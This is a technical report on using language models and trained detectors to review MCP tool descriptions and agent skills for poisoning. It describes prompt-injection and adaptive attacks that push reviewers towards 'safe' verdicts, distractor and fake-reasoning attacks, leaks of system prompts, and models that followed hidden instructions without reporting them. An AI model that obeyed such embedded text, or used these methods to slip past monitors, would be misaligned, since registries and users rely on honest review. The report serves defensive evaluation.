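This case can't show whether larger models are safer. The reports name only strong models of the time, with no small one for comparison. An AI Incident Database entry also says the researchers found the injection poorly crafted, so nearly any judge might have resisted it.

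Attackers who can revise their text are much harder to resist. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) used adaptive attacks to mislead each of four AI code reviewers in over 90% of cases. The reviewers ranged from a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters to a multi-agent system running on GPT-4o. If a reviewer of tool metadata were equally easy to mislead, it would flag at most 10% of attacks even if it recognised every one. A reviewer that failed to recognise 30% of attacks would flag at most 7%, so a larger model's better understanding would raise detection by only about three percentage points against such an attacker.

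## Does reasoning before the verdict protect the reviewer?

Reasoning probably makes a reviewer harder to steer with text that openly asks for a clean verdict. It offers less protection, and could do harm, when the text gives a plausible but false reason to think the tool is safe. The evidence is again indirect, because the models in the relevant studies solved problems, followed instructions or compared answers, rather than reviewing tool metadata.

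### How reasoning could help

A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and each token depends on all the text before it. A reviewer's verdict therefore depends on the harness's instructions and the tool description, and also on the reviewer's own reasoning if it reasons first.

Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the description of an invented tool, `library_hours`, claiming that a security team has already approved the tool. A reviewer that reasons well might proceed like this.

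1. It restates the task, which is to judge the description and not to obey it.
2. It works out what a tool for opening hours needs, namely a branch and a date.
3. It compares each sentence with that purpose and finds one that has nothing to do with opening hours.
4. It writes that this sentence seems to be meant for a reviewer, which is suspicious in itself.
5. It returns the verdict "malicious".

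In the fourth step, the attack becomes evidence against the tool. The second and third steps can also prevent missed detections, because they would expose an out-of-place request even if nothing in the description addressed the reviewer.

### How reasoning could hurt

The reviewed text can also shape the reasoning. In the same example, the model might summarise the description as "returns opening hours and has passed a security review". This summary omits that the claim about the security review comes only from the description. The model may then treat the claim as fact, find nothing else wrong and return "safe". An attacker may also be able to make the model stop reasoning early or reason about something irrelevant.

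A second formula shows which effect is stronger:

**i with reasoning = k × v + (1 − k) × w**

As before, i is the chance that the text steers a reviewer that would otherwise have recognised the attack. The chance that the reviewer adopts the false claim in its reasoning is k. It gives a clean verdict with probability v if it adopts the claim and w if it doesn't.

With invented values of v = 0.90 and w = 0.02, reasoning helps a reviewer that has i = 0.30 without it if k is below about 0.32. If i is already 0.10 without reasoning, k must be below about 0.09. Reasoning therefore helps less when the model is already hard to steer.

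Reasoning could still be worthwhile if it raised i but lowered m enough to compensate. For example, if m fell from 0.20 to 0.10, recall would still improve as long as i rose from 0.10 to less than 0.20. But reasoning doesn't always lower m. In Ryan and colleagues' test on Python packages, a prompt to explore several lines of reasoning raised Qwen-3-4B's F1 score from 0.82 to 0.95 but lowered Gemma-4-31B's from 1.00 to 0.15.

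### More reasoning against explicit instructions

The best-known evidence for protection comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the company's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while producing an answer. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks.

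In the main test, the models solved math problems while an attacker controlled a marked block of text that the prompt told them to ignore. The attacker tried to make the models answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. The attack succeeded more often when the attacker put more examples of wrong answers in the block. But for any fixed number of examples, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned more.

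One published reasoning trace closely follows the protective steps. In it, the model pointed out that the block repeatedly gave 42 as the answer, restated that it had to ignore the block, and correctly multiplied 66 by 53 to get 3,498.

A test with web pages is closer to tool review. The model had to answer a question using a page that contained both the answer and injected instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings.

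Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to make o1-preview produce prohibited content at five levels of compute. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts from the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts needed helps, but only modestly against an attacker who can easily make another 12.

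The attackers in these tests could write only in the input, as a tool author can. One set of attacks went further by replacing words in the block with arbitrary numerical vectors, which requires access to the model's internals. More reasoning also helped against those attacks, but they still succeeded when they used enough vectors.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains for 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a budget of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. Their software ended the reasoning and requested an answer if a model reached its budget, and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

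In the prompt-injection test, each model received a main instruction and data containing an unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B, an open Alibaba model, ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens. With 16,000 tokens, the largest budget, it did so about 75% of the time, so the attack still worked in about a quarter of cases.

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to recall and apply that rule. The Qwen3 agents in *MCPTox* had not been told to judge the text, which may also explain why they obeyed poisoned descriptions more often with reasoning on. A reviewer's prompt can include a rule like Wu and colleagues', so a reviewer is closer to the models they tested.

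However, the baseline is a model with a budget of 100 tokens, not one that answers without reasoning. That budget may cut the model off mid-thought, and it might have done better by answering at once. The 40-point gain for QwQ-32B could therefore overstate what a company would gain by switching reasoning on.

### When the rule is vague

More reasoning didn't always help in tests by Zaremba and colleagues. When an automated attacker reworded requests for prohibited information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. The researchers attribute this to the rewording, which removed the obvious bad intent and made it unclear whether answering would break the model's rules. Wu and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning had little benefit for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget.

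Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies a law. More time helps the judge apply a clear law correctly, but it doesn't make a vague law clearer. They list four requirements for a safe response: the model must be able to separate instructions from data, suitable rules must exist, and the model must know those rules and apply them to the case at hand. They claim to have evidence of improvement only for the last requirement.

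More reasoning should help a reviewer of tool metadata apply a clear rule, such as one against obeying instructions in the description. Whether a weather tool has a legitimate reason to read a configuration file is a much less clear question. The tool's author can supply an innocent explanation, and more reasoning might only make the reviewer more likely to accept it.

### Several reasoned answers instead of one

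A reviewer can also use extra computation to generate several separate answers. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that samples five answers to the same input, each with a system prompt picked at random from five that ask for reasoning in slightly different ways. If the task has a fixed set of valid answers, the defence discards any others and takes a majority vote. If the task allows free text, it groups similar answers, and a judge model picks the one that best fits the original task.

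SecInfer reduced attack success to between 0% and 2% on all four models tested, the open Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and the closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers also compared it with other uses of inference-time compute on Llama 3.1 8B, using the strongest of their hand-written attacks. The success rates below are averages over six tasks.

| Method | Attack success | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
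| No defence | 70% | 0.087 |
| One reasoned answer | 29% | 0.137 |
| Majority vote over several answers | 41% | 0.622 |
| Best of several answers, chosen by a scoring model | 13% | 0.719 |
| SecInfer | 0% | 0.612 |

Asking the model for one reasoned answer more than halved attack success, but part of this drop may not reflect resistance to the attack. Without an attack, the same method reduced accuracy from 41% to 14% on one multiple-choice test and from 26% to 4% on another. The prompt allowed up to 150 words of reasoning, but the software limited the output to 150 tokens, so the model may often have reached the limit before answering, which would also keep it from completing the attacker's task.

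The three free-text tasks don't have this problem, because reasoning barely changed accuracy on them without an attack. With reasoning, attack success on these tasks fell from 83% to 22% on average, so the protection seems real. A harness should still treat an unfinished review as a flag, or an attacker could benefit from making the reviewer run out of space.

The majority vote did worse than a single reasoned answer and took more than four times as long. Liu and colleagues explain that voting works well when errors are independent, but an injected instruction pushes all the answers towards the same error. For a reviewer, SecInfer's advantage over ordinary voting would largely disappear.

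In most of the tests, the attacker wanted an answer that didn't fit the original task, such as "negative" when the model had to name the topic of a news article. SecInfer could discard that answer as invalid. An attacker who wants a reviewer to write "safe" wants one of the reviewer's two valid answers, so SecInfer couldn't discard it as invalid.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SecInfer is much weaker when the attacker's task and the real one are of the same type. When both tasks were to classify a review's sentiment, it reduced attack success only from 90% to 79%. They didn't test a security reviewer, but an injected verdict seems to be the same kind of case. The 79% is therefore a better guide to SecInfer's value for tool review than the near-zero rates, although judging sentiment differs from judging malice.

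A stricter rule would flag a tool if any of the five answers flags it. That would make injection harder, because the attacker would have to steer all five. But if each answer independently had a 3% chance of wrongly flagging a benign tool, the rule would wrongly flag about 14% of benign tools.

PromptArmor, one of the defences that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, is closer to a reviewer because it uses a reasoning model to find and remove injected text before the main model sees it. On Llama 3.1 8B, it left average attack success almost unchanged, at 69%. But it added only 0.001 seconds per item, which leaves almost no time for a second model to reason, so the result is weak evidence against reasoning reviewers.

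### When an attacker can read the reasoning

Wu and colleagues also report an "inverse scaling law", in which robustness falls as the model reasons more. They checked whether malicious text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, regardless of the final answer, so the result is not direct evidence against reasoning reviewers. By that measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

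Their theoretical argument is simple. If each token has at least a probability p of being malicious, then the chance that at least one malicious token appears among L tokens is:

**chance ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L**

With p = 0.0001, the lower limit is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. But the formula doesn't apply to the verdict, because a model can write something malicious and then reject it. A reviewer that quoted an embedded instruction to flag it could even count as a failure. Wu and colleagues consider the result less worrying for prompt injection, where attackers usually care only about the final output. The attacker in this scenario can read the reasoning but can't write in it.

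The measure matters more when a model can act while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues gave open models simulated tool calls during reasoning, the robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. A scanner like AI-Infra-Guard lets its model explore a skill's files before the verdict. More reasoning could give such a reviewer more chances to make an unsafe tool call, which is a good reason to restrict its tools.

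### Fabricated reasoning in the reviewed text

Putting a false argument in the text under review is a better test of the harmful mechanism. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* with 17 models that had to choose the better of two answers. Some tasks had a factually correct answer, and others depended on human preference. The attacker could write only in the input.

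The researchers tried a short cue that imitated hesitation or reflection without giving an argument, which they placed between the two answers. They also tried a fabricated argument for the wrong answer, which they placed after both.

Short cues reduced accuracy by 10% to 15% in the most vulnerable preference tests and typically by 2% to 9% on factual questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 79% to 65% on preference tasks. Reasoning models also kept the same choice about 10% less often than ordinary ones after the researchers added a cue.

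That consistency gap may exaggerate the effect of the cues. The models' settings made their output partly random, so some choices would have changed without any cue. If reasoning models vary more between runs, part of the gap is noise. The cues also appeared between two answers and seemed to push models towards the second one. A reviewer that judges one description at a time has no second answer to be pushed towards.

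Fabricated arguments are closer to what a tool author might write. Reasoning models resisted them better than ordinary models on factual tasks but worse on preference tasks. A brief endorsement of the wrong answer swayed models more than a long argument or one with added self-doubt. On preference tasks, reasoning models kept their original choice only 40% of the time after a brief endorsement, compared with 60% after a fabricated reflection.

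In published reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Wang and colleagues found cases where the models repeated phrases from the fabricated argument almost word for word and mixed them with their own analysis. This is the mistake in the library example, where the model's summary turns an unsupported claim into a fact. But these are selected cases, and the repetition doesn't prove that the fabricated argument caused the wrong choice.

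Warnings helped on factual tasks. Telling reasoning models to beware of common fallacies raised their accuracy by 9% to 10% on chemistry questions with short cues. On the preference test, such prompts mostly failed, and one that asked the models to reflect on their own reasoning lowered accuracy by as much as 8%. Asking a reviewer to reconsider its reasoning is therefore not a safe general remedy.

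Tool review resembles the factual tasks when the reviewer can check a claim, such as by comparing a requested parameter with the tool's purpose. It is more like the preference tasks when the reviewer has to judge whether an unusual request sounds reasonable.

### Reasoning that stops early or goes astray

An attacker can also try to change how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found text that made o1-mini reason less and then give the attacker's answer more often. The text was much less effective on o1-preview. They point out that the operator can detect this attack by monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

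At every level of compute except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers suggest that the models got stuck in unproductive loops. It is also possible that hard cases cause both the long reasoning and the errors. Either way, a harness could send reviews with unusually long reasoning to a person.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, studied a more deliberate diversion. Their attacks added an unrelated problem to the prompt, such as a logic puzzle or a coding task, with an instruction to let it affect the result. The attacker again wrote only in the input. In one test, the model judged which of two responses was better. The table gives the judges' accuracy. The third column shows accuracy under the most harmful type of distractor, and the fourth shows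 the average across four ordinary injection attacks.

| Judge | No attack | Worst distractor | Ordinary injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.0% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5% | Under 1% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 54.0% | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | Under 1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 60.8% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

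Random guessing between two responses should be right far more often than 1% of the time, so the open judges must have been following the attacker almost every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost at most 5.1 percentage points.

The distractors affected the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used 933 tokens per judgment without an attack and 5,793 with a coding distractor, so an attacker could also make reviews slower and more expensive. But ordinary injection misled the open judges almost as badly, and DeepSeek-R1 used far fewer tokens under it, so distraction can't be the main cause of their failure. Every model had reasoning on, so this comparison can't show whether the same judges would have done better without it.

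The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other judges shows that reasoning alone doesn't make a judge robust. Training on examples of these attacks may matter more. Zhang and colleagues report that it improved robustness by more than 50 points on difficult distractors.

### Do larger reasoning models resist better?

Comparisons by model size give conflicting results. The text that shortened reasoning affected o1-mini more than o1-preview, which suggests an advantage for the larger model. But Zhang and colleagues found Qwen3-4B more robust to distraction than Qwen3-8B across their tasks. On the judging task, both failed so completely that the difference between them doesn't matter in practice.

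In the study of fabricated reasoning, robustness rose steadily with size among ordinary Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but much less among DeepSeek-R1 models from 7 to 70 billion. DeepSeek-R1-32B was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B but nearly 15 points less consistent under attack. The newer GPT-5 was among the most robust models, so reasoning doesn't inevitably cause the weakness seen in the DeepSeek models.

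*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) makes the most direct claim against larger reasoning models, finding that they recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant thoughts inserted into their reasoning. A tool author can't insert text there. An author can imitate the format of reasoning inside a description, but the model still receives the imitation as input, and the harness can mark or strip it. The result would matter more if one model's reasoning became the start of another's, because text copied from the description could then enter the second model's reasoning.

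### When each effect should dominate

Reasoning should help most when the attack conflicts with a clear rule and the model has enough room to finish reasoning. A harness can add specific rules so that more attacks conflict with one. For example, it could tell the reviewer to flag any text that addresses a reviewer and to treat claims of approval in a description as unverified. Such rules should lower k, the chance that the reasoning adopts a false claim.

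Reasoning is more likely to hurt than help when the reviewer can't check the tool author's explanation and has only a vague idea of what counts as malicious. For example, a tool might ask for access to a user's files "to speed up later searches", and that reason might be true. Showing the reviewer the code could settle the question, while more reasoning about the same sentence could just make the explanation look better supported. Models that tend to copy the reviewed text into their reasoning would be especially at risk.

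Showing tool authors the reviewer's explanation can also weaken the protection, mostly by helping them on later attempts. If a registry rejects a tool and sends its author the full reasoning, the author learns which sentence caused the problem and can rewrite it. An author who sees only the verdict has to guess, and will probably need more attempts. The success of *ALIBI*'s adaptive attacks on AI code reviewers shows how much revision can achieve.

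Visible reasoning can also reveal the reviewer's instructions. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models had to avoid revealing a secret in their prompt. When only the final answer was visible, a larger reasoning budget raised QwQ-32B's success rate from about 60% to 80%. When the researchers also counted leaks in the reasoning, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell by roughly 60% as the budget grew. A registry that keeps its detection rules confidential therefore has a good reason not to publish the reviewer's reasoning.

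But hiding the reasoning gives the reviewer only limited protection. If the reviewer is an open model in an open-source scanner, the attacker can run both privately, read all the reasoning and revise the description before submitting it. Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

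The registry's own security staff should still see the full reasoning. Zhang and colleagues observed models that, in their reasoning, followed a hidden instruction but didn't mention it in the final answer. Someone who reads only the short explanation attached to a "safe" verdict could miss the best available sign that the tool's author steered the verdict.

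## Can a small trained detector replace a large general model?

A small trained detector can outperform a large prompted model when the items it reviews resemble its training data. On agent skills from familiar sources, a detector with 2 billion parameters caught far more malicious skills than cheap general models did, at about the same false-positive rate. But it flagged more than a third of the benign skills from new sources. GPT-5.5 flagged about 1% of those benign skills, but it missed more than half of the malicious ones.

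### A score instead of a written verdict

A general model follows a prompt to review metadata and writes out its verdict. A trained detector has learned this single task from labelled examples and outputs only a label or a score. Its operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags any metadata that scores above that threshold.

A linear support vector machine is one of the simplest such detectors. It counts the words in a text, gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts, and adds up the results:

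**score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …**

Each x is the weighted count of one word or word pair. Training determines b and each w. The detector flags the text if the score is at least 0.

Suppose someone adds a sentence asking for a clean verdict to the metadata of an invented tool, `library_hours`. The detector cannot obey the sentence and only adds the weights of its words. Its i, or how easily text steers a reviewer, should therefore be low for open instructions. The added words still change the score, so an attacker could try to imitate the wording of benign tools. The detector may also miss an attack that looks nothing like its training data.

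Some trained detectors are built on language models, which makes the protection less certain. They output only a score, but the underlying model may have learned to follow instructions, so an embedded command could still affect that score. The main tests of these detectors don't isolate the effect of text addressed to the reviewer, so a low i is reasonable to expect, but these tests haven't measured it.

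### Perfect scores on MCP tool descriptions

*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of detector on tool descriptions: a support vector classifier, a BiLSTM (an older type of neural network that reads text in both directions) and BERT (a small language model that Google introduced in 2018). The 1,440 descriptions included 485 poisoned ones from MCPTox and benign ones from public code repositories.

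The researchers set aside 10% of the data for testing. They then expanded the training set from about 1,000 descriptions to nearly 4,000 by translating the originals into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean and back into English.

| Detector | Poisoned descriptions flagged (of 48) | Benign descriptions flagged (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's YARA rules | 10 | 6 |
| BERT, not trained for the task | 2 | 16 |
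| BERT, trained | 48 | 0 |
| Support vector classifier | 48 | 0 |
| BiLSTM | 48 | 0 |

The detectors were less accurate when they also had to name the type of attack. The support vector classifier had an F1 score of 90.6% and BERT 88.3%.

With so few test items, the Wilson lower limit on recall is 93% and the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 4%. A bigger problem is that every poisoned description came from MCPTox and every benign one came from elsewhere. A detector could score perfectly by recognising MCPTox's writing style, without learning anything general about malice.

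In an analysis of BERT's decisions, words such as "must", "should" and "will" pushed it towards a malicious verdict, while "get", "list" and "details" pushed it towards a benign one. Honest developers may also use words like "must" when telling agents how to use their tools, so the detector could raise false alarms on other data. It could also miss spoofed descriptions that only make a tool sound attractive, since these may contain few such words. MCP-Guard, which includes a trained classifier, flagged none of these descriptions on TSABench.

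These perfect scores don't show that BERT is a better reviewer than o1-mini, which flagged at most 77.4% of MCPTox's hand-written descriptions. BERT was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, while o1-mini was given a prompt.

Mattsson and colleagues also built a program that checks a tool after the agent selects it and before the call goes through. In MCPTox, a successful attack makes the agent call a legitimate tool, so a check at that point would examine that tool's harmless description. The detector needs to run earlier, when the application loads the list of tools.

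### SkillScreen against general models

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, provide the most useful comparison, because they gave a trained detector and several general models the same text. SkillScreen starts from a 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that had already learned to judge whether a statement follows from a text. It reads a skill's main instruction file, followed by the statement "This AI agent skill is malicious." Its score is the probability that the statement follows:

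**score = e^E / (e^E + e^C + e^N)**

E, C and N are the model's raw outputs for "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". Training adjusted 2.19 million parameters and took under four hours on part of one GPU.

The skills came from *MaliciousSkillBench*. In the "familiar sources" test, the malicious skills belonged to attack families absent from the training data, but the benign skills came from the same collections as the training data. In the "new sources" test, all the skills came from three collections absent from the training data. The table uses each reviewer's default threshold and includes a word-counting support vector machine as a simpler trained detector.

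| Reviewer | Recall, familiar sources | False positives, familiar sources | Recall, new sources | False positives, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |
| Word-counting detector | 94.6% | 8.9% | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5, eight examples in prompt | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 33.7% | 1.1% |
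| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 21.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% | 23.0% | 0.9% |

On familiar sources, SkillScreen and the two cheap general models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, had similar false-positive rates. SkillScreen's recall was 30 percentage points higher than Haiku 4.5's and 39 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. The small difference in false-positive rates can't explain these recall gaps. At a much stricter threshold of 0.99, all five training runs of SkillScreen kept recall above 93%, with false-positive rates between 0.2% and 2.7%.

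SkillScreen is also cheap to run. It scored 1,000 skills in about 4.5 minutes on local hardware, while the general models cost $0.80 to $8.80 per 1,000 skills.

In the same table, GPT-5.5 had higher recall than GPT-5.4 mini in both tests, with no more false positives. Both models come from the same developer and received the same prompt and input, so the result is some evidence for using a more capable model, although GPT-5.5 is also newer.

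Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5 find more malicious skills, and on new sources it lowered recall by 9 points. But it slightly raised the chance that a random malicious skill scored higher than a random benign one, from 91.4% to 93.2%. Reasoning therefore seems to have made GPT-5.5 less likely to flag skills in general, and a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall.

GPT-5.5's low false-positive rate is surprising given its 18.7% in AI-Infra-Guard, but the two tests used different skills and tasks. Huang and colleagues told the models to distinguish malicious behaviour from authorised security and developer work, whereas the earlier test also counted "suspicious" verdicts as flags. A model's tendency to raise false alarms evidently varies with the test.

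SkillScreen's result on familiar sources is also open to doubt. About 76% of the malicious test skills came from collections that supplied no benign skills to that test, so recognising a collection's style could have helped the detector. This can't be the whole explanation, because SkillScreen also separated malicious from benign skills within SkillTrustBench, which supplied both. It flagged only 1.8% of that collection's benign skills, and the reported misses imply that it missed at most about 3% of the malicious ones.

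### Why new sources cause so many false alarms

The word-counting detector in the table is the linear support vector machine from *MaliciousSkillBench*. On skills from new sources, it missed 37 of 839 malicious skills but flagged 340 of 545 benign ones (62.4%). When the training and test skills came from the same mix of sources, its false-positive rate was 9.4%.

Of the 340 false alarms, 293 came from one collection, the ATR Skill Security Benchmark. Its 455 benign skills describe security tools, and the detector flagged 64% of them.

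The underlying problem is that the benign examples lack variety. In the version of the training data that Huang and colleagues used, 97% of the benign skills came from SkillTrustBench, while the malicious skills came from several collections. A detector trained on this data can easily learn that anything unlike SkillTrustBench is malicious. High recall on new sources is then weaker evidence that the detector recognizes attacks, because a detector that flags most unfamiliar skills will also catch most unfamiliar attacks.

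Balancing the malicious and benign classes reduced the word-counting detector's false-positive rate on new sources from 62.4% to 43.3%, still far too high for most uses. Ready-made scanners without a language model also performed poorly. Cisco's scanner flagged 1.1% of benign skills but only 2.5% of malicious ones, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught none of the malicious skills. SkillFortify flagged benign skills more often than malicious ones (49.9% versus 25.3%), so a flag from it was evidence that a skill was benign.

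SkillScreen has the same weakness as the word-counting detector, to a lesser degree. This is clearest on a set of 90 benign and 90 malicious skills made from one template. The benign skills contain harmless commands, such as one that reports disk space, and the malicious ones contain destructive commands. Every trained copy of SkillScreen flagged all 180. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the benign skills, presumably because its verdicts depended on what the commands do. SkillScreen also flagged between 17% and 30% of the benign security tools, while GPT-5.5 flagged 1.1%.

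Because false-positive rates differ so much on new sources, a fair comparison has to fix recall instead. When each reviewer's threshold is set to catch 95.6% of malicious skills, SkillScreen flags 24% to 33% of benign ones, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.5, 80.7% for Haiku 4.5 and 83.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. SkillScreen is the best of these for an operator who wants to catch nearly all malicious skills.

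That comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models. They wrote their probabilities as part of the answer and used only 13 to 60 distinct values on familiar sources, which left few thresholds to choose from. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling or the models' internal probabilities would give finer scores.

SkillScreen's advantage might disappear at a low false-positive rate. It scored all 90 benign template skills, which make up 17% of the benign test set, at 0.998 or higher. Getting the false-positive rate down to about 1% would therefore require a threshold above 0.998, which would probably let many malicious skills through.

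### Reading a model's internal states

A detector can also use a large model without prompting it for a judgment. A language model computes internal values called hidden states as it processes text, and a small classifier can learn to predict from them whether the text is malicious. *LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven unmodified models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. Each model processed the user's task and the whole skill package once, and the detector classified the input before the model generated any text or called a tool.

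LatentTriad produces three scores. The "boundary" score comes from the last position in the input, after the model has read everything. The "operation" score comes from the skill's instructions and code. The "geometry" score measures whether the skill's stated purpose, its operations and the full context relate to each other as they do in benign skills. The scores combine as follows:

**risk = max(boundary, min(operation, geometry))**

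The detector blocks a skill if the risk is at least 0.5. A high boundary score is therefore enough on its own to block a skill, but a high operation score also needs support from the geometry score.

The data consisted of 5,830 skills in malicious and benign pairs, and both skills in each pair came from the same source. This design is better than the one for MCP tool descriptions because a detector can't infer the label from the source. LatentTriad's F1 score was between 99.0% and 99.2%, but nearly 90% of the skills came from one collection. When the five collections were weighted equally, F1 fell to between 93.0% and 94.6%, and the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to between 8.0% and 11.2%.

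The size of the underlying model made no visible difference. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B both scored 94.3%, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the lowest score, 93.0%.

Training mattered much more. Mistral-7B caught 20.5% of malicious skills when asked directly whether each skill was malicious. LatentTriad, which uses the same model's hidden states, caught 99.5%. The direct question was a weak baseline because the test only compared the probabilities of the words "Malicious" and "Benign", without any reasoning. Still, the gap suggests that a model can contain useful information that a simple prompt doesn't bring out.

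LatentTriad also performed poorly on skills from new sources. When Yu and colleagues left a whole collection out of training, mean F1 fell to 73.2%. Some of what the detector learned carried over, but at its fixed threshold it did only slightly better than flagging every skill, which would have scored 66.7% because half of the skills were malicious.

### Helping a compact model without training it

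*SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does not depend on labelled training examples. Its four-step review gives a compact general model, Gemma4:e4b, evidence that ordinary software has already extracted.

1. Fixed analysers search the package for behaviour such as access to sensitive files, network connections and hidden code.
2. The compact model reads the main instruction file and infers what the skill is for and what access it should need.
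3. The harness matches each finding with the surrounding code or text.
4. The compact model judges whether the skill's purpose justifies the findings.

| Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% | 0.905 |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 5.0% | 0.966 |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 73.7% | 4.8% | 0.807 |

The false-positive rate stayed near 5% on all three benchmarks, whereas the rates of trained detectors jumped on new sources. Recall varied more and was lowest on the third benchmark, which contains malicious skills from public registries.

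SkillLite raised F1 by 9.2 to 73.6 points over a direct prompt across all 15 combinations of five compact models and three benchmarks. Both the software and the model's judgement contributed. On SkillTrustBench, recall fell from 96.1% to 32.6% without the analysers and to 29.2% without the step that infers the skill's purpose.

Ou and colleagues show that a better harness can greatly help a small model, but their main comparisons don't include a large one. SkillLite is also still a prompted reviewer, so it lacks whatever protection a detector might gain from outputting only a score.

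### How easily can an attacker rewrite the text?

SkillScreen's recall fell only from 96.6% to 96.0% when another model reworded 200 malicious skills but left their commands unchanged. It fell to 67.5% when the harmful commands were no longer visible in the main instruction file. These were fixed rewrites, and an attacker who could see the detector's scores might reduce recall further.

A general model that reads only the same file would also lack that evidence. Giving the detector the supporting files could help it catch hidden commands and raise fewer false alarms. A version of SkillScreen that reads whole packages had 99.0% recall and a 0.33% false-positive rate on SkillTrustBench, though it had also trained on skills from that collection.

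Yu and colleagues tested LatentTriad against an adaptive attack, in which software used the detector's scores to rewrite combinations of skills over seven rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, only one of the 642 attacks that LatentTriad had initially blocked got through. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the software produced valid rewrites for only nine of those attacks. One success in nine is compatible with a true success rate from 2% to 43%.

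### What training buys and what it costs

The value of training depends on how many false alarms an operator must accept for each extra attack caught. The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious.

| Sources | Reviewer | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | SkillScreen | 96 | 327 |
| Familiar | GPT-5.5 | 72 | 69 |
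| New | SkillScreen | 97 | 3,564 |
| New | GPT-5.5 | 43 | 89 |

For each extra malicious skill it catches, SkillScreen adds about 11 false alarms on familiar sources and about 64 on new ones. The first rate may be acceptable for a registry with staff to check flags, but few registries could handle the second, which would mean reviewing a third of everything developers submit.

An operator may not notice the problem before deployment. Huang and colleagues also used data from the training sources to set a lower threshold, meant to catch 99% of malicious skills. At that threshold, SkillScreen flagged 8% to 11% of benign skills from those sources, but 56% to 64% of benign skills from new ones. The researchers recommend training on benign skills from more sources. An operator should also measure the false-positive rate on benign items from its own registry, including security tools and others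 with unusual but legitimate instructions.

The case for a trained detector is weaker for MCP tool descriptions than for skills. Mattsson and colleagues didn't test their detectors on poisoned descriptions from outside MCPTox, so their perfect scores don't show how well the detectors would do on a new attacker's text. A better test would keep entire sources of both poisoned and benign descriptions out of the training data, as the tests on skills did.

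## Which model is worth deploying as a reviewer?

A reviewer's errors usually cost far more than running it does. At the rates measured on agent skills, the model with the highest recall is the best choice only if a missed attack costs more than about 160 human checks. It also loses that lead if embedded text steers it in a few percent of attacks. Two cheap models from different families could do better, as long as they don't miss the same attacks.

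### What errors cost

A team can compare reviewers by their expected cost:

**expected cost = cost of review + misses × harm per miss + false alarms × cost of a human check**

This assumes that a person checks each flag, which is how Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models on software packages. The formula leaves out checks on correctly flagged tools, but there are at most 100 of these in the example below, and the number hardly differs between reviewers.

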